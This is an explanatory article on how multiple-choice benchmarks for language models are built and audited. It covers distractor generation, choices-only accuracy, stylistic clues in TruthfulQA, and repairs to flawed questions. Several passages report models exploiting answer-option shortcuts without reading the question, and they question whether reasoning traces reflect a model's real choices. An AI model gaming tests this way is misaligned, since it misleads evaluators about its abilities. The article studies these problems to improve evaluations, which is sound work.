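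Newer models are much better at following programs. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), models had to predict results without answer options or running the code. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, gave the exact final output for 93.0% of shorter runs and 77.0% of longer ones. When asked for the values of variables during or just after a loop, it was right about 65% of the time.

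A model can get better at predicting a program's output without getting better at programming. *CWM* (2025) introduced Meta's Code World Model, which was trained partly on step-by-step records of Python programs running. According to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, adding those records to the training of a small version raised its output prediction score from 44.6% to 73.9%. But its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by developers, went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

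*Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey, interprets the experiments on this kind of training more favourably and concludes that it can directly improve later performance. But the survey groups the run records with practice in working software environments, and the practice may account for the improvement. The flat SWE-bench score suggests that predicting outputs may not be a substitute for fixing software, though the score comes from one small model.

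### The same questions about code, without options

*Build-and-Find* (Lin, 2026) used newer models to compare choosing and writing. Coding agents built a small database or web framework from a specification. Other agents received the finished code, but not the specification, and answered 15 multiple-choice questions about how it worked. One question was about how the web framework arranges the pieces of code that handle each request.

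The agents answered 96.7% of the questions correctly with the code. Without it they scored 97.2%, because they could recognise the most sensible design among the options. Lin then removed the options from eight of the questions that agents had found hardest to answer without the code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each answered these eight questions three times with the code and three times without it.

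| Format | Correct with the code | Correct without the code |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Free answers | 38 of 48 | 13 of 48 |

Whether an agent had read the code made a large difference to its scores on free answers, but no visible difference when it chose from options. The sample is small, since each total repeats the same eight questions, and Lin was the only person who graded the free answers. A language model also graded them as a check and agreed with Lin on 82 of the 96.

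The code itself probably caused most of the wrong free answers from agents that could read it. A later audit found that, for three of the eight questions, the code didn't clearly do what the specification required. Those three questions accounted for eight of the ten errors. On the other five, agents answered 28 of 30 correctly with the code and 9 of 30 without it.

### Making a long answer into one "best" option

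Summaries and explanations can't be checked by running them, as code can. Suppose a radio report says that a library closed because its roof was unsafe and that its books went to a school. A listener who writes "the library closed because of its roof" has given one of the two main facts, so a grader could award half marks.

A multiple-choice question might ask for the best summary and offer "The library closed because its roof was unsafe, and its books went to a school" as the correct answer. The test maker has already chosen the important facts and put them in order, so the question no longer tests the test taker on coverage or structure.

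A listener who knows only part of the answer also gets either full marks or none, depending partly on the distractors. If all three distractors give a wrong reason for the closure, a listener who remembers only the roof gets full marks. If they all mention the roof but are wrong about the books, the same listener has to guess, with a one in four chance of being right. Preference pairs also reduce long answers to a single choice, because a judge picks the better of two whole answers to help train a model.

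Test makers may rewrite the correct answer as well. *SWE-QA* (2026), a test of code understanding, starts with a correct explanation and three distractors. A language model then rephrases the correct explanation to match the distractors in style, structure and terminology. This keeps the correct answer from standing out, but it may also remove any good organisation the original explanation had.

### Matched questions about long recordings

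In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a correct multiple-choice answer predicts a good open-ended one. They asked 1,080 questions in both formats about recordings lasting from ten minutes to over two hours. A language model first wrote each question as multiple choice, and the researchers' system then turned it into an open question with a rubric, so the comparison covers only questions that suit multiple choice.

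Each rubric has essential criteria, which cover the direct answer and have a weight of 1, and supporting criteria, which cover further details and have a weight of 0.5. Language models grade the content for each criterion as wrong (0), partial (0.5) or correct (1). Some criteria also require a time in the recording, accurate to within five seconds. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each type, and an answer meets the essential one but gives the correct supporting detail with the wrong time. The answer earns 1 for the first criterion and 0.5 for the second, so its total is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 out of a possible 1.5, or 83%.

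Huang and colleagues compared the two formats on five commercial models (three versions of Gemini and two of Qwen3.5-Omni). The models chose the right option 68.6% of the time. Their free answers averaged 53.8% on the rubric for questions where they chose correctly and 34.1% for questions where they chose wrongly.

The researchers used the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well the multiple-choice result separates good free answers from bad ones. The AUC is the probability that a random question the model answered correctly in multiple choice has a higher rubric score than a random one it answered wrongly, with a tie counting as half. For example, if the correct choices have rubric scores of 90% and 40% and the wrong ones have 40% and 20%, there are four pairs. The correct choice has the higher score in three and ties in one, so the AUC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. An AUC of 0.5 means that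 the choice carries no information about the free answer, and 1 means perfect separation.

Huang and colleagues describe the measured AUC of 0.65 as barely above 0.5. That is a little harsh, since the average rubric scores differed by almost 20 points. The rubric is also demanding. GPT-5.4 averaged only 56.5% on it when it could read the detailed written description the questions came from, so an average of 53.8% after a correct choice is less alarming than it sounds. Errors by the language models that graded the answers would also weaken the measured link. Even so, a correct choice is poor evidence that a model can answer a particular question well in its own words.

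The researchers also sorted the results into four groups. They counted a free answer as a pass at 80% or above and as a fail at 20% or below. About 39% of the results fell in between, which they set aside. The percentages below are shares of all the results.

| Multiple choice | Free answer passed | Free answer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong | 6% | 15% |

The models picked the correct option in 19 of the 34 cases (56%) where their open-ended answer clearly failed. Blind guessing would give 25%, so the options helped in some way beyond allowing a lucky guess.

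For example, one question asked when the first customer testimonial begins in a recording of about ten and a half minutes, with the options 8:24, 9:10, 8:12 and 6:42. All five models correctly chose 8:12. Without options, they answered 4:55, 8:44, 1:14, 8:31 and 5:28, which all scored zero. None of them could have reached 8:12 by picking the option closest to its free answer. The closest option to 8:31, for instance, is 8:24. It seems more likely that the models could recognise the right moment when given a specific time to check, but could not work out the time themselves.

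This difficulty was concentrated in questions about timing, where rubric scores were 53% as high as multiple-choice accuracy. The models did poorly on counting questions in both formats. On a question about the sound of the room, all five models chose "dry close-mic studio" and gave the same description when they had no options to choose from.

The options can also mislead a model that would answer correctly without them. On one question about summarising a recording, all five models answered correctly in free text but got it wrong in multiple choice. Four of them chose a more dramatic wrong option.

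Medical questions have shown the same effect. *ClinEdge* (2026), a test based on real patients, put six cases to seven models in both formats. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, the format changed whether the model passed. Ten of these models' results were passes only with a free answer, and six were passes only with options. Six of the ten came from one case of neck-spine degeneration, which all seven models passed with free answers but only one passed with options. In the other five cases, four changes favoured free answers and six favoured multiple choice.

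## Writing the wrong options

Most open-ended tasks come with a correct answer at best, so anyone who turns one into a multiple-choice question has to find or write the wrong options. Those options largely determine how hard the question is.

### What a distractor has to do

A distractor must be wrong, and it should tempt someone who has a particular misunderstanding of the subject. It should also resemble the key in length, style and kind, so that its appearance doesn't reveal that it's wrong.

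In the earlier example of 17 × 24, a pupil who forgets to carry gets 388. One who multiplies only the tens together and the units together gets 200 + 28, or 228. One who treats the 2 in 24 as two instead of twenty adds 34 to 68 and gets 102. These numbers make better distractors than 391, 410 and 435 because a pupil who makes one of these mistakes will find the result on the list and choose it. But a pupil can still rule out all three without working out the product. Both 228 and 102 are less than 17 × 20, which is 340, and 388 is not a multiple of 3, as any multiple of 24 must be.

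*Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang, 2026) discusses a question that asks for the common name of H₂O, with hydrogen, oxygen and air as the original wrong options. Hydrogen and oxygen could tempt someone who recognises the letters in the formula but doesn't know that the compound has a separate name. A small language model suggested helium, nitrogen and carbon instead, which are also chemical elements but don't correspond to any obvious mistake. Students tend to ignore options like that. According to *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of students' answers to maths problems, the wrong option that students choose least usually matches no coherent misconception, and may be an implausible number or have the wrong format.

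### Rules from human exams

Thomas Haladyna and other specialists in educational testing have turned these requirements into rules for question writers, such as basing wrong options on mistakes that students make and keeping the options about the same length. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) cites a list of 19 common flaws, including uneven length, implausible wrong options and negatives in the question. Test takers can exploit such flaws, for example by ruling out absurd options or by choosing a broad term that covers every option they know to be correct.

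After an exam, examiners usually count a distractor as functioning if at least 5% of candidates chose it. *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam* adds the condition that candidates who choose the distractor should tend to do worse on the whole test. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates choose one distractor and average 45% on the test, while 10 choose another and average 80%. Both distractors pass the 5% rule, but the second attracts strong candidates, so it may be ambiguous or even correct.

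Many distractors in real exams don't function. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* found that only 13.8% of questions written by teaching staff had three functioning distractors, while over 70% had one or two. It also cites a review by Haladyna and Downing, which found that about two-thirds of four-option questions had only one or two functioning distractors and that no five-option question had four. Question writers often run out of plausible mistakes and add filler options.

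For this reason, many researchers recommend fewer options. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* cites a meta-analysis in which Rodriguez concluded that three options (the correct answer and two distractors) are best in most settings. Questions with fewer options take less time to write and answer, so an exam can include more of them, but guesses are more likely to be correct.

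Cutting the number of options can also remove distractors that work. *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions* compared three-option and five-option exams for senior medical students. In the three-option exams, 44% of distractors didn't function, compared with 56% in the five-option exams. But a five-option question has four distractors, so it still had about 1.8 functioning ones on average, compared with 1.1 for a three-option question.

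The case for three options is weaker when the test taker is a language model, which can read ten options almost as easily as three. Another language model can also write the extra distractors, so the quality of the options matters more than the writer's time.

### Where wrong options come from

Subject experts can base wrong options on mistakes they have seen, but their time is expensive. The cheapest alternative is to reuse the correct answers to other questions. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, did this for TriviaQA, a collection of open-ended trivia questions. One question asks which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment, and its listed answer is Norway. Its wrong options, drawn at random from the answers to other questions, were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". None of these is a country, so a system can pick Norway without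 knowing anything about capital punishment.

Borrowing wrong options from other questions works better if the questions are closely related. For a reading test, Hangya and colleagues borrowed answers only from questions about the same passage, so the wrong options at least came from that passage.

They also showed a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, five examples and had it write what they call "smart" distractors. For the capital-punishment question, these were Germany, Italy and Poland. All three are European, so a system now needs to know some history. But Italy isn't clearly wrong. It abolished the death penalty for ordinary crimes in 1889, more than a decade before Norway did, although Mussolini's government brought it back in 1926.

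Test makers can also collect the wrong answers that models give when they see no options, and use those as the wrong options. Hangya and colleagues describe a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, that another team made this way. These options are mistakes that models really made, but they reflect the weaknesses of particular models at a particular time, and a newer model may make none of them.

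For programming questions, Hangya and colleagues took the wrong options from the original test, which included one faulty version of each correct program. Each question had only two options, so blind guessing would succeed half the time.

### Choosing distractors by strength

A test maker with a supply of candidate options can keep the ones that fool a model most often. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, developed a procedure for doing this, called Iterative Distractor Curation, to improve questions used in training. A model answers the same question several times, and each distractor gets a strength, which is its share of the wrong choices:

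strength = times the model chose this distractor ÷ times it chose any wrong option

If the model never chooses a wrong option, every distractor has a strength of 0.

Suppose a question describes a heavy drinker who is confused, walks unsteadily and has abnormal eye movements, and asks which vitamin the patient most likely lacks. The key is thiamine, and the distractors are vitamins B12, C and K. With invented counts and eight answers per test, the procedure might run like this:

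1. **Test the original options.** The model chooses thiamine six times and B12 twice. B12 has a strength of 2/2, or 1, while C and K have 0. Only B12 stays.
2. **Fill the gaps.** A language model proposes folate and vitamin B1. Vitamin B1 is another name for thiamine, so an equivalence check rejects it, and the generator proposes niacin instead. In a new test, the model chooses thiamine three times, B12 twice, niacin twice and folate once. B12 and niacin each have a strength of 2/5, or 0.4, and folate has 1/5, or 0.2. All three are above 0, so the set is full.
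3. **Try to replace the weakest.** The generator proposes vitamin B6 in place of folate. The model now chooses each of the four options twice, so B6 has a strength of 2/6, or 0.33. That beats folate's 0.2, and B6 takes its place. If nobody had fallen for B6, folate would have stayed.
4. **Repeat, then choose a set.** Guo and colleagues ran seven rounds of filling and replacing. The procedure then looks back at every set it has recorded and finds those with the most distractors of non-zero strength. Among these, it picks the one on which the model scored lowest.

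Strength is a rough measure. In the first test, B12 had the highest possible strength even though the model was right three times out of four, because the formula doesn't account for how often the model is wrong. Small samples also make it unreliable. In their study of distractor strength, Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers per question. If a model chooses a distractor 5% of the time, which would be enough to keep it in a human exam, there is a 66% chance that it won't appear among eight answers and the procedure will discard it.

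In the example that Guo and colleagues publish, the question is which heart murmur a doctor would expect to hear in a particular patient. They report that the model always answered correctly with the original options, and that the procedure then found three effective wrong options. But the three wrong options they print at the end are identical to the three at the start. They may have printed the wrong list, or the same options may have looked useless in one sample and effective in another.

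### Wrong options that turn out to be right

Any search for tempting wrong options is liable to find correct ones too. If the equivalence check had missed "vitamin B1", the model would probably have chosen it often, and the procedure would have counted it as an excellent distractor.

Guo and colleagues counted how often this problem arose in 5,000 medical exam questions, with seven rounds for each. The check flagged 652 candidates as meaning the same as the key, in 222 questions (4.4%). Four of these candidates were exact copies of the key. The rest worded it differently, as with giant cell arteritis and temporal arteritis, which are two names for one disease.

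The true number of second correct answers is probably higher, because the language model doing the check is told to flag a candidate only if it means exactly the same as the key. If a question asks for a vitamin found in whole grains and the key is thiamine, niacin passes the check even though it is also correct.

The generator may also misinterpret the question. In the heart example, its explanation treated the key as a sign of a leaking mitral valve, but the patient's test results suggest a hole between the heart's two lower chambers. A generator that misreads the key can't be relied on to check that its own suggestions are wrong.

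Some older generators repeated the correct answer as a wrong option. In tests by Alhazmi and colleagues, one method based on T5, a small language model from 2020, did this on 36% of questions in a general-knowledge set. GPT-3.5, given five examples, never did it on the same set. Comparing each option's text with the correct answer catches these repeats, but Alhazmi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't identify a differently worded option that is also a valid answer.

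An option can also be partly right. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, includes "partially valid" distractors, which human question writers marked in advance as the strongest. Language models wrote most of them. Models gave these distractors a higher probability than the correct answer about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that the question writers could judge a distractor's strength well. But these options were strong at least partly because they contained some truth, and a test that gives them no credit scores a nearly correct choice the same as a wild guess.

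Comparing the choices of strong and weak models could reveal some of these options, but Guo and colleagues' procedure uses only one model to measure strength.

### Telltale wording

Even a distractor that is definitely wrong can fail because of how it is written. In *SUREON*, Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) built a test about surgical videos from the commentary surgeons had recorded with them. A language model turned the commentary into questions and correct answers but made up the distractors, which tended to be shorter and vaguer. For a question about why the surgeon moves some tissue aside, the options might be "to expose the duct before clipping it", "to stop bleeding" and "to improve access". A system might pick the first just because it is the longest and most specific.

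Perez and colleagues tried to fix this in two ways. First, they retrieved up to 100 correct answers to similar questions and gave them to the generator as examples of style. Second, they had three different language models write six distractors each, then drew the final set at random from all 18, making sure the options didn't all come from one model. They hoped mixing would hide each model's typical phrasing.

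The test of the repair gave language models the question and options without the video. One model had been trained on questions and options of the same kind, and the other had not. With three distractors, chance accuracy is 25%.

| Source of the wrong options | Untrained guesser | Trained guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 57.7% | 81.8% |
| Correct answers to other questions | 55.6% | 69.9% |
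| Qwen, without example answers | 44.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen, with example answers | 41.5% | 78.3% |
| Three models mixed, with example answers | 40.1% | 78.9% |

The repair worked fairly well against the untrained guesser but hardly at all against the trained one. Example answers lowered the untrained guesser's score by 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the generator. Mixing generators worked little better than using Qwen alone.

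Answers borrowed from other questions held up best against the trained guesser. They are real answers, so their style doesn't set them apart from the correct one. But they gave little protection against the untrained guesser, probably because many of them didn't fit the question.

Since rewriting the options wasn't enough, Perez and colleagues also removed questions. They discarded 62% of the training questions they checked because at least one guesser could reliably answer them without the video. For the test questions that survived a similar check, they drew new sets from the 18 distractors until a more heavily trained guesser failed, and dropped the question if 32 attempts weren't enough.

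Without the video, a Qwen model trained on the same data scored 36.5% before this last step and 21.4% after it. A Gemma model that had played no part in the process scored 23.2% before and 22.9% after. The step therefore mainly removed clues that the Qwen model had learned to use.

Selecting options this aggressively may also have left some distractors that are defensible answers. Expert surgeons scored 64.9% on the finished test, but only 35.1% on questions about why a surgeon performed an action. Perez and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of inferring a purpose from a video. But a surgeon can have several reasons for one action, and the answer key includes only the reason mentioned in the commentary, so a distractor could also be correct. A surgeon had approved the distractors for every question, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

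### Options that resemble one another

Mixing generators may have helped so little because language models tend to write the same wrong options. Zotos and colleagues had five models write new wrong options for university and school science questions. The models often wrote the same options as each other, but they matched the human-written ones much less often. A test maker who relies on one model therefore gets a narrow range of mistakes, and adding a second model may not widen it much.

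Zotos and colleagues also looked at how common each option is in ordinary text. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, for example, Paris is by far the most common. They retrieved Wikipedia passages related to each set of options and counted how many passages matched each option best. On a set of four-option school science questions with the original wrong options, always choosing the most common option scored 34.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

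When the largest Qwen model wrote new distractors, the share of questions where the correct answer was the most common option rose to 39.0%. With distractors from Gemma and GPT-OSS, it fell to 20.4% and 19.4%, which is below chance. Generated options can therefore strengthen, remove or reverse a clue to the correct answer, depending on which model writes them.

### Do people or models write better distractors?

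On some measures, generated distractors now score higher than human-written ones. Alhazmi and colleagues asked three academics and three doctors to rate the distractors for 30 questions. Those from GPT-3.5, which had seen examples from similar questions, averaged 3.51 out of 5 for difficulty, compared with 3.28 for the original ones, though both the difference and the sample are small.

They also had two small language models answer the questions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, T5 scored 68.0% with the original distractors and 50.3% with those from GPT-3.5. But crowd workers, who generally weren't subject experts, had written the original SciQ distractors. On medical exam questions, T5 scored 21.8% with the original distractors and 21.1% with the generated ones. Those questions have five options, so T5 was barely above chance with either set, and the comparison can't show which set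 was harder.

Generated options can also be hard for models but easy for people. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model write the wrong options for NEST, a test about videos of young children with their caregivers. The generator received five frames from the video along with the correct answer and other human notes, so it could refer to things that were on screen. On questions about the consequences of an action, people scored 94.0% and the best model scored 59.6%. Most of the wrong options must therefore have been clearly wrong to a person who had watched the video.

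The models may have misunderstood the videos, so that gap doesn't show that the options were unusually tempting. The choice of generator may also matter, because a model's distractors may be especially tempting to that model and others in its family. Six of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested on NEST belong to the same family as the generator, Qwen, and one of the six is the generator itself.

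Models and people also tend to choose different wrong options. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models simulated school students answering maths questions. The simulated students' most common wrong choice matched the real students' on only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model, which is not much better than chance.

Sometimes a model picks a distractor because of a single word. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a wrong option 97% of the time on a physics question that 87% of first-year students answered correctly. The researchers blamed the word "comoving", which came from a translation, and reran the question with "attached" instead. By Guo and colleagues' formula, an option that attracted nearly all of those errors would count as a very strong distractor, even though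 it exposed a problem with the wording rather than a misunderstanding of physics.

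## Testing whether the options give the answer away

A school science question asks which resource is renewable and gives the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Many people would pick trees, the correct answer, even with the question covered up.

Test makers can check a whole collection of questions for clues by showing a system only the options and measuring how often it picks the correct one. This rate is called choices-only accuracy. If the options contain no clues, it should be close to what random guessing would give.

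### Prompting a model or training one

The simplest test is to prompt an existing model with only the options and tell it to choose. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this with four models on three sets of questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

A test maker can also train a model to pick the correct answer from the options alone, by giving it many sets of options with the correct one marked, and then test it on new sets. The model can learn the habits of whoever wrote the questions, such as making correct answers longer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, this way. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, it scored 41% after training and 23% when only prompted, compared with 10% for random guessing.

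Neither version can prove that a collection is free of clues, because a low score may only mean that the model missed them. Chandak and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, an older and smaller model. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU, but on MMLU-Pro it did no better than always giving the same answer, because it failed to learn from questions with ten options. Testing MMLU-Pro with DeBERTa alone would therefore have revealed no clues. A stronger model might also find clues that Qwen3-4B missed, so each score is only a lower bound on how well the options alone separate right answers from wrong ones.

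A high score without the question shows that the options contain clues, but a model that can read the question may not use them. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this, citing *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024), which introduced a set of 820 questions to check whether models rely on such clues. However, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, a comparison of 27 models, found that reasoning models are especially good at using the options.

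### Putting the scores on one scale

A score of 40% is further above chance with ten options than with four. To compare such scores, assume that a system knows the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. With *k* options, its accuracy *A* is then:

A = a + (1 − a)/k

Solving for *a* gives:

a = (kA − 1)/(k − 1)

The normalised score *a* is 0 at chance and 1 when every answer is correct. On MMLU, Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 39%, so *a* is (4 × 0.39 − 1)/3, or about 0.19.

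| Collection | Options | Choices-only accuracy | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 0.91 |

MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, but the classifier's input included neither the image nor the question. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to remove its faults. Models that were only prompted did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better. The selection had removed clues that the prompted models could use but left others that a classifier could learn.

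The classifier's accuracy is almost the same on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but its normalised scores are very different. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the six extra wrong ones. If the classifier could recognise all six and did as well on the original four as it did on MMLU, it would score 39% on MMLU-Pro, close to the 41% it actually scored. The extra options may therefore have made the answer almost no harder for a trained system to guess, although the two datasets also differ in their questions.

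Some clues are obvious once pointed out. One MMLU-Pro question asks which cell components bacteria lack, and the correct option lists six components while most of the others list three. Another asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine options end in "J/K", the unit of entropy, and the correct one is "0" with no unit.

*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training AI models, gives the formula some support. The formula closely fitted the scores of four models as the number of options rose from one to ten, although the one-option point was certain to fit. But it can mislead when clues rule out some options without identifying the answer. A system that could rule out two of the four options in every question, then guessed between the other two, would score 50% on average, or 0.33 when normalised, even though the options never fully gave away an answer.

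### TruthfulQA and its repair

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It was originally open-ended and listed several wordings of many answers to help with grading. In the multiple-choice version, these paraphrases appeared together as options. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and its four options are smoking weed, smoking marijuana, drug use and the loss of childhood innocence. The first two mean the same thing, so neither can be the single correct answer. The correct answer is the last, which stands out because the other three are all about drugs.

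In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, calculated that simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden. A language model applying the rules scored about 67%.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a new version of their benchmark, TruthfulQA v2, in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They paired each correct answer with one wrong answer, which they chose by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in format and length. With only two options, a model can't find the correct answer by picking the odd one out.

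Evans and colleagues also argued that the fault had probably not affected earlier results much. Their reason was that nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the original five or six, whereas a model that relied on the paraphrases should have done better with more options. But blind guessing also works better with two options, which weakens this argument. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. If the paraphrases let it identify another 10% of the answers, its five-option score would rise to 76%, still below its two-option score of 80%.

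The new version has its own clues to the correct answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured six surface features of each answer, including its length, how much it hedges and how many negative words it contains. A simple statistical classifier using only these features identified correct answers with 68.9% accuracy. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of false ones. This is partly because the questions are about misconceptions, which true answers often deny.

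Those six features contain no facts about the world, so the 68.9% must come from style. Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which uses Qwen3-4B, scored 83% on the same version, but it can also draw on facts the model learned in training. An option such as "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" is recognisably false without the question. Some of the 83% may therefore reflect the knowledge that TruthfulQA is supposed to test.

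Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that most reinforced the stylistic pattern, which left 476 of the original 790. Their classifier scored 52.2% on these, close to chance, so the six features no longer help much. However, a language model trained on the remaining pairs might still find other clues.

### Working out the hidden question

A model can also answer correctly without seeing the question by inferring it from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that models often do this, so high choices-only accuracy is not always a flaw. They gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, ARC (school science questions), MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without reasoning step by step first. All of them beat chance from the options alone,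 and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

The researchers then read 180 of the reasoning traces, the text in which a model works towards its answer, from three models' choices-only attempts on ARC. They sorted the traces by strategy:

- recalling facts about the options
- ruling out options that are false
- noticing what some of the options have in common
- guessing the hidden question
- using a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

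The question about oil, coal, trees and aluminium comes from this study. The model identified two possible odd ones out, trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal. It chose trees on the grounds that a school test was more likely to ask about renewable resources.

When a trace included a guess at the question, the researchers checked whether the guess meant the same as the original question. On ARC, the guess did in 83% of cases where the model chose the right answer, but in only 9% of cases where the model chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

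A model that reconstructs a question and then answers it has used much of the knowledge the question was meant to test, so its success without the question isn't evidence that it would use a trick when it could read the question. On ARC and MMLU, the models also did far better with the question than without it, so clues in the options can't explain their whole scores. The SuperGPQA results are more worrying. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered without reasoning, they did almost as well without the question as with it, though reasoning widened the gap.

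### How much the traces prove

The difference between 83% and 9% doesn't show that guessing the question led to the right choice. Suppose a model picks trees as the odd one out and then makes up a question to fit. That question will probably be about renewable resources, because little else sets trees apart from the other three options. If the model picks aluminium instead, its question will almost certainly be wrong. Correct choices and correct guesses would then occur together even if the guesses had no effect on the choices.

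Another of the study's results supports this doubt. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found no significant difference in success between traces where the model guessed a question and traces where it didn't, on either ARC or MMLU. Shallow cues predicted failure on ARC but not on MMLU.

The researchers also tested whether the traces reflected how the models chose. GPT-5 correctly identified the model's chosen option from a trace more than 90% of the time, but a made-up justification would pass that test too. They also altered 42 questions, for example by repeating the correct option or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. This is better evidence, but a model that mentions obvious changes might still not mention a slight difference in length. The researchers treat the traces as only "soft evidence".

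Other studies support the general claim without relying on traces. *From Small to Large* (2026) asked models to reconstruct hidden medical questions from their four options. The strongest model succeeded about 25% of the time, although the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) examines 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. One asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Anyone who knows the civil code will recognise the first as its wording. Simple rules such as picking the longest option never scored above 30.1% on the full set. GPT-5.6, shown only the options, scored 51.5% even on a subset filtered to make this harder, so it was probably using legal knowledge.

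Ovcharov also tested whether models had memorized the exam by hiding a wrong option from each question and asking them to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the hidden option in 8.6% of cases, but it scored no higher than usual on those questions when given only the options.

Answering correctly from knowledge is still a problem if the test is supposed to measure something else. For example, a candidate who recognises the wording of a law hasn't shown that they can apply it to a case.

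*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a tool for checking questions, applies this distinction. It reports a shortcut only when models find the answer without seeing the question and also guess the question wrong. This lowered the share of suspect questions in TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. The 6% probably undercounts questions with clues in their options, because a model can use a clue and still guess the question correctly. Namjoo and colleagues' result also shows that stylistic clues are widespread in TruthfulQA.

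### Checking and repairing a question

For someone writing questions, the traces are useful even if they don't prove how a model chose, because they can point to a fault that the writer can then see. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger give an example that suggests a procedure:

1. Run the test. The question is which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picks the car engine.
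2. Read the trace. The model chose the engine because it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen. That has nothing to do with chemistry.
3. Repair the question or drop it. The researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which also gives off heat by burning fuel but does belong in a kitchen. If the trace had shown the model inferring the question and applying chemistry, the writer might have left the options alone.
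4. Run the test again. The model now picks the glass bottle as the odd one out, which is wrong.

In step 4, the model still relies on which option is the odd one out, but that clue now leads it to a wrong option. Although this is fine for one question, if a writer did the same to every question, a system could learn that the odd one out is never correct.

Ovcharov ran into this problem when he replaced distractors with correct answers to other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. He considers the new set just as exploitable, since an adversary could do the opposite of what the model does. He overstates the danger, because ruling out the model's choice and guessing among the other three options would score only 27.7%. But a classifier trained on the new options might do better.

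A model's bias toward one answer position can distort the results of the first step. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered exam questions, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions, so this bias could explain why it scored above chance. To control for position bias, Ovcharov put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn, as Manh and colleagues did with coding questions. On a sample of 400 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 35.7% and GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2%, both well above the 25% expected by chance.

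The writer can also check whether a model uses the question when it is shown. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes pairing each question with the options from a different question. If a model relies on the question, its accuracy should then fall to chance.

The rerun should include models that were not used in the repair. Ovcharov had Claude Haiku 4.5 guess the answer to each exam question eight times from the options alone, shown in random orders, and dropped the questions it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. He recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain.

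Someone also has to check that the repaired question is still sound. *BenchMarker* tested three language models on fixing writing errors in TruthfulQA questions, and the models introduced new errors in 56% to 68% of the questions.

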